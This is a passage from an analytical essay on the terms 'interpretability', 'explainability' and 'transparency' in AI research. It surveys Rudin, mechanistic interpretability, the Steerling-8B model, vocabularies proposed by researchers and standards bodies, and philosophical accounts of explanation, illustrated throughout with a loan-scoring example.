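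The critics can also overstate their case. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) opposes the view that any match between a post-hoc explanation and a black box's reasoning is due to chance. The surrogate matches the loan model's outputs because the bank fitted it to them, not by chance. A more practical worry is that whoever supplies the explanation can rig it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites several demonstrations that malicious providers can manipulate local explanation methods, and a readable model gives them less room to do so.

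### Where the division strains

Other researchers have adopted Rudin's distinction and found it hard to maintain. Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs (2022), in *Interpretability versus Explainability*, say that interpretable machine learning builds "glass-box" models while explainable AI examines black boxes, and that neither is a subset of the other. Yet they also call interpretation and explanation the two main concepts of explainable AI, which places interpretability within the field they had separated it from.

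A model's design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that many designs proposed as inherently interpretable later turned out not to provide faithful explanations. Its example is attention, the part of a language model that weighs the other words in a text. Several studies found that these weights are not a reliable record of which words mattered, even though they can be read directly and look like one.

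The largest exception to Rudin's division is mechanistic interpretability, a research programme that analyses black boxes after they have been trained. That timing puts it on the "explainable" side, but its practitioners call it interpretability. They have some justification in Rudin's own terms, because her division assumes that work done after training produces a second model that imitates the network, whereas they try to find out what the network itself computes.

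### What "mechanistic" means

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. At the time, most machine learning research was about classifying images, and most interpretability research produced heat maps of important pixels, which drew growing scepticism. Olah wanted a name to distinguish his work on *circuits*, groups of connected neurons within a network that carry out a particular task. In 2021, after members of the group had moved to Anthropic, they described the aim as reverse-engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

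The term "mechanistic" then spread to work that had little to do with the original contrast. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current senses. In the *narrow technical* sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how it gets from input to output. Their example is a language model that continues the sequence ABABA with B, using components called *induction heads* that attend to whatever followed an earlier A. The *broad technical* sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not. The *narrow cultural* sense covers work by a particular community, which formed largely on forums and among people worried about the risks of advanced AI. The *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

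Suppose a researcher at the bank finds that she can read an applicant's debt from the values in a middle layer of the scoring network. This finding is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, because the network might contain the information without using it. If she changes those values and shows how the score responds, her work comes closer to the narrow technical sense. Some researchers would still require the entire causal path from application to score. That standard would exclude even induction heads, which are only one step in the process. The local surrogate is not mechanistic in either technical sense, because it does not examine the inside of the network. Whether any of this work is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who she is and where she entered the field.

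The cultural senses of "mechanistic" explain some otherwise puzzling classifications. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the community, counted *activation patching* as mechanistic. This technique copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The guide credited the technique to a paper called ROME but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that the community now uses gradient-based attribution, which is related to the heat maps that Olah had wanted to leave behind.

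They blame a historical accident for much of the confusion. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. When the circuits researchers moved from images to language in 2021, they pursued similar goals with similar methods, often without knowing the earlier work. The older community complained that its work was being reinvented, but then increasingly adopted the new label, "mechanistic interpretability", partly because it attracted students and funders. Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Saphra, still use the label in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which surveys the state of the field for AI safety.

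### A philosophical defence of studying black boxes

The philosophers Kästner and Crook agree with Rudin that common explanation methods don't give enough detail about what a black box is doing, but they draw a different conclusion. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* they criticise the field for a "divide-and-conquer" strategy of matching a separate method to each audience and question. A counterfactual can help a refused applicant, and a local surrogate can help someone choose between two classifiers. But even many such results together don't show how the system works as a whole, and people need to know that to anticipate what it will do in new situations.

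One example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heat map would show that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers looked inside the network and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

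Kästner and Crook therefore recommend treating complex networks as biologists treat organisms. Researchers break a capacity down into simpler functions (*decomposition*), assign each function to a part of the system (*localisation*), and check the result by rebuilding the system from those parts (*recomposition*). Olah and his colleagues did all three with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons in the early layers into families, and traced the connections back to the input. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers say that a few English sentences can describe the algorithm. To check this, one of them set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded very similarly to the same images.

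This comes closer to answering Rudin than the loan surrogate does, because the short description describes the network's own parts. But the responses are only highly similar, not identical, and the description covers a fraction of one image model.

Kästner and Crook consider several doubts about going further. Nobody can inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, but they reply that researchers look for patterns, which often recur. If researchers lack the concepts to describe what they find, they can invent some, as biologists did. Neuroscience has not yet explained the brain, but Kästner and Crook answer that researchers know every weight of an artificial network and can perform any experiment they like on it. The work is slow and expensive, but findings about one model may transfer to others, and requiring such slow work could give democratic institutions time to respond.

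These replies show that the programme is not hopeless, but not that it will provide knowledge of a whole system before people have to decide whether to use it. Rudin's alternative is available at the time of that decision. Kästner and Crook accept that the programme may be worth pursuing only where the stakes are high. They also expect that once researchers have worked out an opaque system's structure, they may be able to re-engineer it as an interpretable one, which both camps would then want.

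### Language models built to be interpretable

Rudin's examples of interpretable models were mostly small. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey attempts to apply her approach to much larger models. They sort the designs by five principles: computations with a clear mathematical form, internal variables that match human concepts, separate directions for separate factors, specialised modules, and sparsity, which leaves most parts inactive at a time. They call a method *intrinsic* if its interpretable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them alters the output directly.

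That test sets a different boundary from Rudin's. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also lie on the path of the computation, though nobody designed them to be readable. Intrinsic designs also vary in strictness. In a *concept bottleneck*, a network first predicts named concepts, such as "stable income", and then bases its output on those alone. This tends to reduce accuracy, so hybrid designs let other information reach the output through a side channel. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrids blur the distinction but still classify them as intrinsic.

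The most ambitious claim comes from the company Guide Labs, which in *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates (a word or piece of a word) to the input, to human concepts and to training data. In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026), the company's chief executive, Adebayo, describes the goal as models engineered from the start to be "auditable, steerable, and understandable".

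Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, explain how it works. Before a language model chooses a token, it has a list of numbers called a hidden state, h. Steerling-8B splits this into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 that an automated pipeline attached to the training text. u is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, which the model forms on its own, and e is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible token is the sum of the contributions from every concept and from e.

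Madsen and colleagues stress that this sum is exact. But e is defined as h − k − u, so the parts would add up however little the concepts explained. In the loan model, for example, the bank could split its score into a readable part, x1 − 2·x2, and a remainder, x1·x2. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, the readable part is −5 and the remainder is +12. Her score is 7, so the bank approves her. The split is exact, but anyone who looked only at the readable part would expect a refusal.

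The company recognises this danger and trains the model to rely less on the remainder. Its definition of "inherently interpretable" has five conditions. The variables named in an attribution must take part in computing the output, the attribution must predict the effect of changing them, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The human descriptions of the variables must be accurate, and the variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction. A model could meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth if, for instance, a variable labelled "sports" also carried information about gender. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The large network that produces h remains as hard to read as any other, so Steerling-8B is far from simulatable in Lipton's sense.

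The developer of *Steerling-8B* reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that the penalty for the added structure doesn't grow with scale, and that its measures of interpretability improve. The developer chose these measures itself. In a forum thread about the model, one reader worried that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this worry, because changing a concept's weight does change the token scores, but the concept still may not mean what its label says.

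Steerling-8B's design was meant to replace the work of studying a model after training, but its unknown concepts still require that work. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of these concepts, which nobody trained the model to learn, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The design gave the company separate variables to examine, but it had to find the concepts as a mechanistic interpretability researcher would.

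The judge in Rudin's example would learn less from a model of this kind than from the three rules. She can read the rules and see that they don't use the seriousness of the charge. If a concept labelled "seriousness of the charge" contributed zero to a prediction, she would know only that this variable had no effect at the last step. The same information could still affect the prediction through an unknown concept or the remainder.

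## The view that the field should agree on one vocabulary

Rudin, the mechanistic researchers and Guide Labs all use some form of the word "interpretable" to describe their work, but each means something different by it. Some researchers think the field should settle such differences by agreeing on what its words mean. Between 2019 and 2022, at least five groups proposed a shared vocabulary, and standards bodies and the European Union have since put some of the same words into official documents.

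### Why agree at all

Researchers can build on each other's results only if they are working on the same problem. The *XAI Handbook* argues that they often aren't, because one group takes an explanation to be an approximation of a complex model and another takes it to be a statement of what caused a decision. It therefore makes little sense to ask which group's method explains better. The Handbook points to research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier fail. Researchers in that field proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack, and others soon showed that many of the defences didn't work.

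People from different professions also have to cooperate on these systems. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, in *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI*, use a car to illustrate the difficulty. If someone asked how transparent the car was, engineers would think of how the pistons and other parts make the engine run, while legislators would think of whether the driver has enough information to start, stop and steer.

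Regulation is another reason given for a shared vocabulary. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, expected standard terms to matter more as regulators began to require explainable AI. They cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. The *XAI Handbook* adds that the GDPR's "right to an explanation" is so ambiguous that companies might bypass it entirely. But according to the Handbook, companies could do this by obtaining informed consent and offering safeguards such as human intervention. A better definition of "explanation" wouldn't prevent this.

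### Five proposals

Clinciu and Hastie looked up "transparent", "intelligible", "interpret" and "explain" in the Cambridge, Oxford and Longman dictionaries and set the entries beside quotations from research papers. The dictionary definitions barely differ. Something transparent is clear and easy to understand, something intelligible is clear enough to be understood, and "explain" appears among the meanings of "interpret". Clinciu and Hastie therefore drew their own diagram of overlapping regions, in which transparency is the largest and contains the other three. A transparent system can become intelligible through explanations, interpretations or both. They warn against using the terms interchangeably, because interpreting a model and explaining why it behaves as it does are fundamentally different activities.

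Their diagram leaves out post-hoc interpretation, the source of most of the difficulty. Suppose the bank keeps its unreadable network and sends the refused applicant the weights of a local surrogate. Raj would call this system explainable even though its model is opaque. The diagram has no place for an opaque but explainable system, because everything explainable in it is also transparent.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in which Arrieta and colleagues surveyed about 400 contributions, defines five terms and treats *understandability* as the central one. A model is understandable, or equivalently intelligible, if a person can grasp how it works without having its internal structure explained. It is transparent if it is understandable by itself. *Comprehensibility* is a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form people understand. This definition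 derives from Michalski's earlier view that learning programs should produce symbolic descriptions like those a human expert might give.

Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability because whether anyone understands a model depends on the person as well as the model. They start from the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. They replace the person giving the explanation with a model, and add that the audience determines which details are suitable and whether they make anything clear. They therefore define explainability as the details and reasons a model gives a certain audience to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. By this definition, the bank's system could be explainable to its programmers but not to its applicants.

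The five definitions don't fit together very well. Arrieta and colleagues first describe interpretability as how far a model makes sense to an observer, and say that people also call this transparency. They then define it as the ability to explain, or to provide meaning, in understandable terms. The loan formula makes sense to an observer without explaining anything, while a network that comes with a good letter could provide an explanation without itself making sense to an observer. The inconsistency is awkward because Arrieta and colleagues criticize others for confusing interpretability with explainability.

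The *XAI Handbook* defines fewer terms but gives more guidance on using them. It defines an *explanation* as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps people understand something related to those facts, and an *interpretation* as the assignment of meaning to that description. The facts must be undisputed, such as a network's weights or its output for a particular input. Under the handbook's approach, anyone proposing a method should state its input, its output, how it gets from one to the other, and what the output means, including whether it has a causal meaning.

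The Handbook applies this to LIME, SHAP and MDNet. MDNet is a network that helps diagnose bladder cancer by writing a report on an image and producing a heat map for each word. LIME and SHAP work from the model's inputs and predictions, whereas MDNet's maps come from values inside the network. None of the three supports a causal interpretation.

This vocabulary is useful for the bank's letter. The surrogate's weights (+2.5 for income and −1 for debt) and the Shapley values (+1.75 and −2.25) appear to be conflicting answers to the same question. In the Handbook's terms, both are descriptions drawn from the same kind of fact, the model's outputs, but each needs its own interpretation. The weights are local rates of change, while the Shapley values are shares of the gap from the average applicant. If the bank had to print these interpretations beside the numbers, the applicant would be less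 likely to mistake one kind of number for the other.

The Handbook claims too much, however, when it says its definition guarantees fidelity because an explanation applies a well-defined procedure to true facts. The bank fits its surrogate to real scores by a standard procedure, yet the surrogate still gets some applicants wrong, so a reader can infer something false from an explanation that started with true facts.

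In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach complain that most earlier definitions let researchers label their techniques without helping them find their way around the field. They list 17 common terms, from "observability" to "sensemaking", and organise them around *explainability*, which they define as insights that lead to understanding. Nine other terms, including transparency, interpretability and intelligibility, name properties that allow a system to convey information, which can serve as evidence, a reason or a justification. People then interpret or reason about this information, and under the right circumstances they come to understand something.

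What people understand also depends on what they already know. A small decision tree can be both transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read it and what its features mean. As the tree grows, people can still see all of it but can no longer reason about it, so it stops being explainable. A program can make it explainable again by searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and showing the person only what differs. Even small trees can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important one.

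Sokol and Flach also deny that simulatability is enough for understanding. The refused applicant could put her figures into the loan formula, get −0.5, and still not know what to change. To find out whether she understood, they would question her, much as a teacher tests a pupil. This gives explainability a standard of success that the other definitions mostly lack. The nine property words, however, share a single description, which doesn't help a researcher choose between "interpretable" and "intelligible".

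The broadest of the five proposals came from an online round table that Graziani and colleagues held in April 2021, to which they invited 18 experts. Its taxonomy covers eight fields, including law, ethics, sociology, labour rights and healthcare. The main definition borrows from mathematical logic, where interpreting one theory in another means translating it so that every theorem stays valid. Under this definition, an AI system is *interpretable* if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language humans can understand without affecting the system's validity. In some cases, Graziani and colleagues also allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible.

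If the bank's network computes exactly the loan formula, the formula is a perfect translation. The local surrogate approximates the network and turns some of its approvals into refusals. The relaxed definition might count the surrogate as a translation, but it sets no limit on how many decisions a translation may get wrong.

Beside this global definition, the taxonomy lists separate ones for particular fields. In EU law, interpretability means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic, significance and expected consequences. In sociology, it must define a relationship of trust between human and machine. The taxonomy works better for translating terms between fields than as a standard. Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another, and hope to make people aware of the differences while offering common terms.

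Even the people who proposed it had difficulty applying it. They recommend local techniques for achieving interpretability because these let users interpret single outcomes. But in their table of techniques, they classify none of the four local ones as achieving interpretability, not even local surrogates and counterfactual examples.

### Three official vocabularies

Unlike researchers, standards bodies and legislators can write a definition into a document that other people have practical reasons to follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), distinguishes three terms by the questions they can answer: what happened in a system (*transparency*), how the system made a decision (*explainability*), and why it made that decision and what that means to the user (*interpretability*).

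NIST's full definitions are broader than these questions suggest. It defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are interacting with it. This information ranges from the training data and the model's structure to who decided to deploy the system. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose.

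A bank following NIST's definitions would tell the applicant that a model scored her and who is responsible for it (transparency). It would describe how the model combines income and debt (explainability). It would also tell her that the bank refused her because her debt was too high for her income, which the model uses as a sign that she may not repay (interpretability). NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

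The international standards organisations ISO and IEC took a different approach in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. ISO/IEC (2025) admit that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", and that people discuss the same methods under the names of explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. The specification is meant to help organisations comply with legal requirements whichever of these labels the law uses, so it adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods may produce explanations for people and may also enable them to interpret a system.

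ISO/IEC introduce their definitions with the words "for the purposes of this document", so they make no claim about how researchers should use the terms. They also list many groups with an interest in explanations, including developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", who would include the loan applicant. A system could be explainable to one of these groups and not to another.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all three ideas but assigns each to a different party. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so if the bank bought its model from a software company,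 the company would owe the bank transparency, the bank's staff would interpret the output, and the refused applicant could ask the bank for an explanation.

"Transparency" serves two purposes in the Act, according to *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the proposal that became the Act. One is to empower users. People overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output so that they can decide to disregard or override it. The other is to show compliance, for example through technical documentation that sets out the system's general logic. A loan officer might need a page about when to distrust the score, whereas an inspector would need the design specifications, and neither document would meet the other reader's needs.

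Companies still have time to work out what Article 13 requires. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Where the vocabularies agree and clash

| Vocabulary | Transparency | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation |
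|---|---|---|---|
| Clinciu and Hastie | The widest category, which contains the others | One way to make a system intelligible | Another way, which improves the user's understanding |
| Arrieta and colleagues | The model is understandable by itself | How far a model makes sense to an observer; also the ability to explain | Details and reasons that a model gives a certain audience |
| *XAI Handbook* | Not one of its two basic terms | Assigning meaning to an explanation | Describing facts so as to help people understand |
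| Sokol and Flach | A property that lets a system convey information | Another such property | Insights that lead to understanding |
| Graziani and colleagues | People know the role of the components and can simulate the system | Someone can translate the system's workings and outcomes without affecting its validity | The branch of research that generates explanations |
| NIST | People can get information about the system and its outputs | The meaning of the output, given the system's purpose | A representation of the system's mechanisms |
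| ISO/IEC | Grouped under explainability | Grouped under explainability | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| EU AI Act | Enough clarity for deployers to interpret the output | What deployers do with the output | What an affected person can request |

These vocabularies agree with one another more than the definitions by single authors do. Several tie explanation to understanding, and Arrieta and colleagues, Sokol and Flach, NIST and ISO/IEC all say that whether an explanation succeeds depends on who receives it. By these four accounts, attaching a list of numbers to every output makes a system explainable only if the numbers mean something to the people who receive them.

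The sources disagree most about "interpretability". Arrieta and colleagues' first definition applies it to the model, NIST applies it to the output, and the *XAI Handbook* applies it to someone's reading of an explanation. Suppose one bank publishes its readable loan formula but never tells applicants why it refused them, while another keeps its unreadable network secret but tells each refused applicant the reason. By Arrieta and colleagues' first definition, the first bank has an interpretable model and the second has only an explainable one. NIST's definitions reverse the labels. The first bank provides explainability because it has represented its model's mechanism, and the second provides interpretability because it has told people why it refused them. NIST thus assigns "how" and "why" as Rogha does, and contradicts Raj.

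ISO/IEC avoid this clash by using a single word, so both banks might count as explainable to some audience. But a customer can no longer tell from the word which of the two banks she is dealing with. An author who wants to make Rudin's point about the difference needs extra terms, such as "inherently interpretable components" and "post hoc methods", which are headings in the specification.

The clash over "transparency" is between knowing how a model works and having the right information about a system. A company could give the bank's staff an excellent manual on what the score means and when it tends to fail, without revealing anything about the network. The manual might meet much of Article 13, but it would not meet the global definition of Graziani and colleagues, under which a person must be able to simulate the system. The published formula is transparent in their sense, but NIST would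 still call for information about the training data and who approved the model.

### One more definition each time

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that each adds another set of definitions. Graziani and colleagues tabulate the terminology of 16 earlier works before offering their own. Those works include the *XAI Handbook* and the survey by Arrieta and colleagues, both of which had set out to clear up the confusion. Sokol and Flach also discuss both as part of the disorderly literature they hope to organise.

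Agreement may still be possible despite this record, since a few years is a short time for a field to change its habits. But a researcher who already has a working definition gains little by switching to another, especially if the new one would make her earlier papers read oddly. A clear proposal can help even if the field doesn't adopt it, because authors can cite it to say which sense they mean. This is close to what Lipton asked for, and it requires each paper to define its terms but not to use the same definitions as other papers.

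A better reply for supporters of a fixed vocabulary is that laws and standards don't need researchers to agree. A contract can define "month" as 30 days without changing what the word means elsewhere. ISO/IEC can define "explainability" for one document, so that a bank and its auditor know what they are checking, while Rudin keeps using the word for explained black boxes. Neither use is mistaken, as long as readers don't apply one setting's definition in the other.

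Such a definition can still be good or bad. Sovrano and colleagues draw on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The replacement should keep many of the old concept's uses (*similarity*), belong to a clear and exact framework (*exactness*) and prove useful in further work (*fruitfulness*). They apply these criteria to the information that goes into explanations, but the criteria can also be used to judge official definitions. NIST's "interpretability" does poorly on similarity, because an engineer who has read Rudin will expect the word to describe the model. ISO/IEC's "explainability" is closer to common usage but not very exact, since it doesn't specify how well the audience must comprehend the reasons or how anyone would check.

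That gap matters because a standard can acquire legal force. Sovrano and colleagues note that the proposed AI Act presumed a system safe if its designers followed certain technical standards, which makes the measurements in those standards important. They want any measure of explainability to cover the risks to people's rights, work for every type of model, suit different audiences and purposes, and give reproducible results. A one-sentence definition provides none of this. Two auditors could accept the ISO/IEC wording and still disagree about the bank if one interviewed applicants and the other only read the letter.

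Legislators also don't always use their power to define terms. Graziani and colleagues report that the law does not precisely define AI explainability. They found that the draft AI Act left explainability and traceability out of "transparency", though an EU expert group had earlier included both. If the text stayed unclear, they expected the EU's Court of Justice to interpret it, probably with help from other branches of science. Expert witnesses for each side would then bring the researchers' disagreement into court by citing different surveys.

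A definition also cannot guarantee that anyone can do what it requires. Graziani and colleagues cite a study that tested the legal requirements on a COVID-19 case and concluded that complex deep learning models are hard to reconcile with EU data protection law, especially where explanations have to be legible to non-experts. They also cite the view that the "explanations" computer scientists produce may not be the meaningful information about a system's logic that the law requires. The bank and its regulator could agree on every word in Article 86 even if nobody knew how to explain the network to the applicant.

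## The view that interpretation makes an existing explanation easier to understand

The philosophers of science Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks of any size are already explainable, in the same sense as magnets and cells, but that people lack an explanation they can understand. On this view, interpretation turns an existing explanation into one that its audience can follow.

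Erasmus and colleagues question a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Many people assume that the most accurate models have to be complex, that complex models are less explainable, and that nobody can judge whether to trust a model without an explanation. If so, nobody can judge whether to trust the most accurate medical systems, which is strange because accuracy is normally a reason for trust. Erasmus and colleagues think the puzzle arises because people say "explainable" when they mean "understandable".

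### Four accounts of explanation

In Erasmus and colleagues' scheme, every explanation has an explanandum (what is explained), an explanans (what explains it) and a process that connects the two. Philosophers disagree about what that process has to be. Erasmus and colleagues apply four well-known accounts to a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In clinical use, its grades matched expert assessments 90% of the time across four grades of density.

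| Account | What does the explaining | Example | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A deduction from at least one law and some particular facts | A steel bearing moves because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close | The weights, the architecture and the values of one image entail the grade |
| Inductive-statistical | A statistical law and particular facts that make the event more probable | A patient has breast cancer because she carries a mutated BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk | The training procedure and training images make accurate grades probable |
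| Causal-mechanical | Physical processes and the interactions between them | Headphones cancel noise because a sound wave meets its inverted copy | The image passes through the layers, whose nodes send each other signals |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps | Cells make proteins when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and moves through it | Nodes and layers pass signals along, from the input to the final grade |

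Carl Hempel developed the first two accounts, beginning with a paper he wrote with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. Wesley Salmon proposed the third in 1984, and several philosophers have since developed versions of the fourth.

The deductive-nomological account is the easiest to apply to the refused loan. The general premises are that the model's score is x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2 and that the bank refuses anyone who doesn't score above 0. The particular facts are an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5. Together they give a score of −0.5, so the refusal follows. If the bank used a network with a million weights instead of the formula, the premises would fill a book, but the refusal would still follow from them.

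A deduction of this kind has to be sound, so its premises must be true. Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be true *factivity*, and Erasmus and colleagues apply it to all four accounts. They count something as an explanation if it maps accurately onto the world through one of the four processes, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying.

### The indefeasibility thesis

From this they derive their "indefeasibility thesis", that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They argue for it one account of explanation at a time. If someone replaces a law in a deduction with several more detailed laws that together entail it, whatever followed before still follows. A physicist could add friction, the magnet's starting distance and the laws of motion to the explanation of the steel bearing's movement. Fewer people would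 follow the result, but it would still explain the movement. Similarly, someone who discovers more parts in a mechanism still has a mechanism, though a more complicated one.

Irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but they don't make it fail. If someone explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had put a hex on it, the deduction still works. It would fail only if the added premise contradicted what scientists know, for instance by claiming that only hexed salt dissolves.

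The statistical account is harder to fit to the thesis. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with a certain record default, and that a bank uses this to explain why one of them did. It then learns that he had a wealthy guarantor, and that only 10% of such borrowers default. With this added, the premises make his default improbable, but Hempel required them to make it highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation has become less successful but is still an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the BRCA1 mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it lowered the risk. A better reply would be that the content of the new fact weakens the explanation, not the added complexity, since adding a fact that left the default rate at 90% would not have weakened it.

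However, complexity can prevent understanding. Erasmus and colleagues draw on recent philosophy to argue that understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, such as an ability to grasp it. People must therefore be able to explain something to understand it, but they can also explain things without understanding them, as students often do. If there is a trade-off with accuracy, it is between accuracy and understanding.

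On this view, "explainable", like Zerilli's "tractable", applies to every AI system. An engineer who calls deep networks unexplainable usually knows that they consist of arithmetic, so she may agree with Erasmus and colleagues about every fact. They would say that she is really asking for explanations people can understand.

### Interpretation as a step between explanations

On this view, interpretation is something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable. The original explanation is called the *interpretandum*, and the more understandable one that results is the *interpretans*. Interpreting a network therefore means interpreting some explanation of what it does, and something is interpretable if someone can provide an interpretation of it.

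Erasmus and colleagues sort interpretations in three ways. The resulting types are easiest to see if the bank's starting explanation derives the refusal from the network's million weights, and if the network computes exactly the loan formula.

A *partial* interpretation keeps the same explanandum. The bank could replace the weights with the formula and derive the same refusal from it. It could also keep the premises and the conclusion and look for a shorter deduction between them, as a mathematician might want to do with a proof that relies on a computer. A *total* interpretation changes all three parts of the explanation. In their example, an explanation of a tissue classification refers to a variable v. The interpreter learns that v stands for radiologically white tissue and substitutes that phrase throughout, so that even the conclusion is about tissue. Writing "debt" for x2 throughout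 the bank's derivation would also be a total interpretation.

An explanation is *local* relative to another, more *global* one if it explains a subset of the same things. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" explains everything the network does. The loan model allows a similar step. Among applicants with an income of 1, the score is

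f(1, x2) = 1 − 2·x2 + x2 = 1 − x2

so the bank could tell the refused applicant that, at her income, the score is 1 minus her debt. This rule is simpler than the full formula and exactly true of everyone who shares her income. Anyone who thinks of local explanations only as surrogates like LIME's would miss it, because it involves no approximation at all.

An *approximative* interpretation replaces the model with a surrogate, so the bank's local surrogate is both local and approximative. An *isomorphic* interpretation presents the same thing in a more familiar form, as the formula does for the network. The boundary between the two types is not sharp. A decision tree can approximate a network to any desired accuracy, but for useful networks a very close approximation tends to require a very large tree. Pruning the tree makes it less accurate. If it instead grows until it matches the network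 almost perfectly, its only remaining advantage is that people may find trees more familiar than networks.

Someone who understands one version of an explanation may not understand an equivalent version, just as someone who understands a sentence in English may not understand its translation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't determine which version is better until someone has decided what makes an explanation understandable to a particular audience. An auditor who has to check a thousand decisions would probably want the formula, while the applicant might do better with the rule for her own income. Under the theory, both are interpretations of the same derivation.

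### A fifth account

The indefeasibility thesis also depends on which accounts of explanation one considers. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts it for all four accounts but points to an influential fifth, Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* account. According to Kitcher, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. For example, Newton's laws explain the motion of planets, projectiles and tides from the same few premises. The patterns must also restrict what can be put into them, since otherwise a rule of logic such as "if A then B; A; therefore B" would unify everything.

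The breast-density network does poorly by this standard. Its pattern is strict, because only pixel values can go into the first layer. But deriving its output requires an enormous number of premises about weights, and these yield conclusions only about images of breast tissue. Joining all the weights into one long premise would only hide how many there are. Prasetya concludes that neural networks are generally not explainable in the unificationist sense.

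Erasmus and Brunet's (2022) reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, distinguishes being an explanation from being a good one. They concede that adding a description of a network can make a set of arguments less unified. But they say a derivation from a less unified set still explains, because Kitcher requires only that the derivation belong to some set that unifies scientific beliefs. Prasetya had already noted that Kitcher's account draws no sharp line between unifying a little and not unifying at all. Whether the network's derivation counts as an explanation therefore depends on how much unification one requires, and Erasmus and Brunet require very little.

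They also argue that unification is a quality of theories, not of single explanations, and that research on neural networks has plenty of it. Researchers train many different systems by gradient descent, the standard procedure. The architecture of the breast-density network can also sort ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories, and the method of approximating a network with a decision tree works on many networks. This is a fair description of the research, but it does not address explanations of single decisions. Knowing that the bank trained its model by gradient descent, like thousands of others, does not explain why the bank refused this applicant and approved another.

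Prasetya proposes asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are. Erasmus and Brunet, on the other side of the dispute, agree and would say the same of every phenomenon.

### Páez's objections

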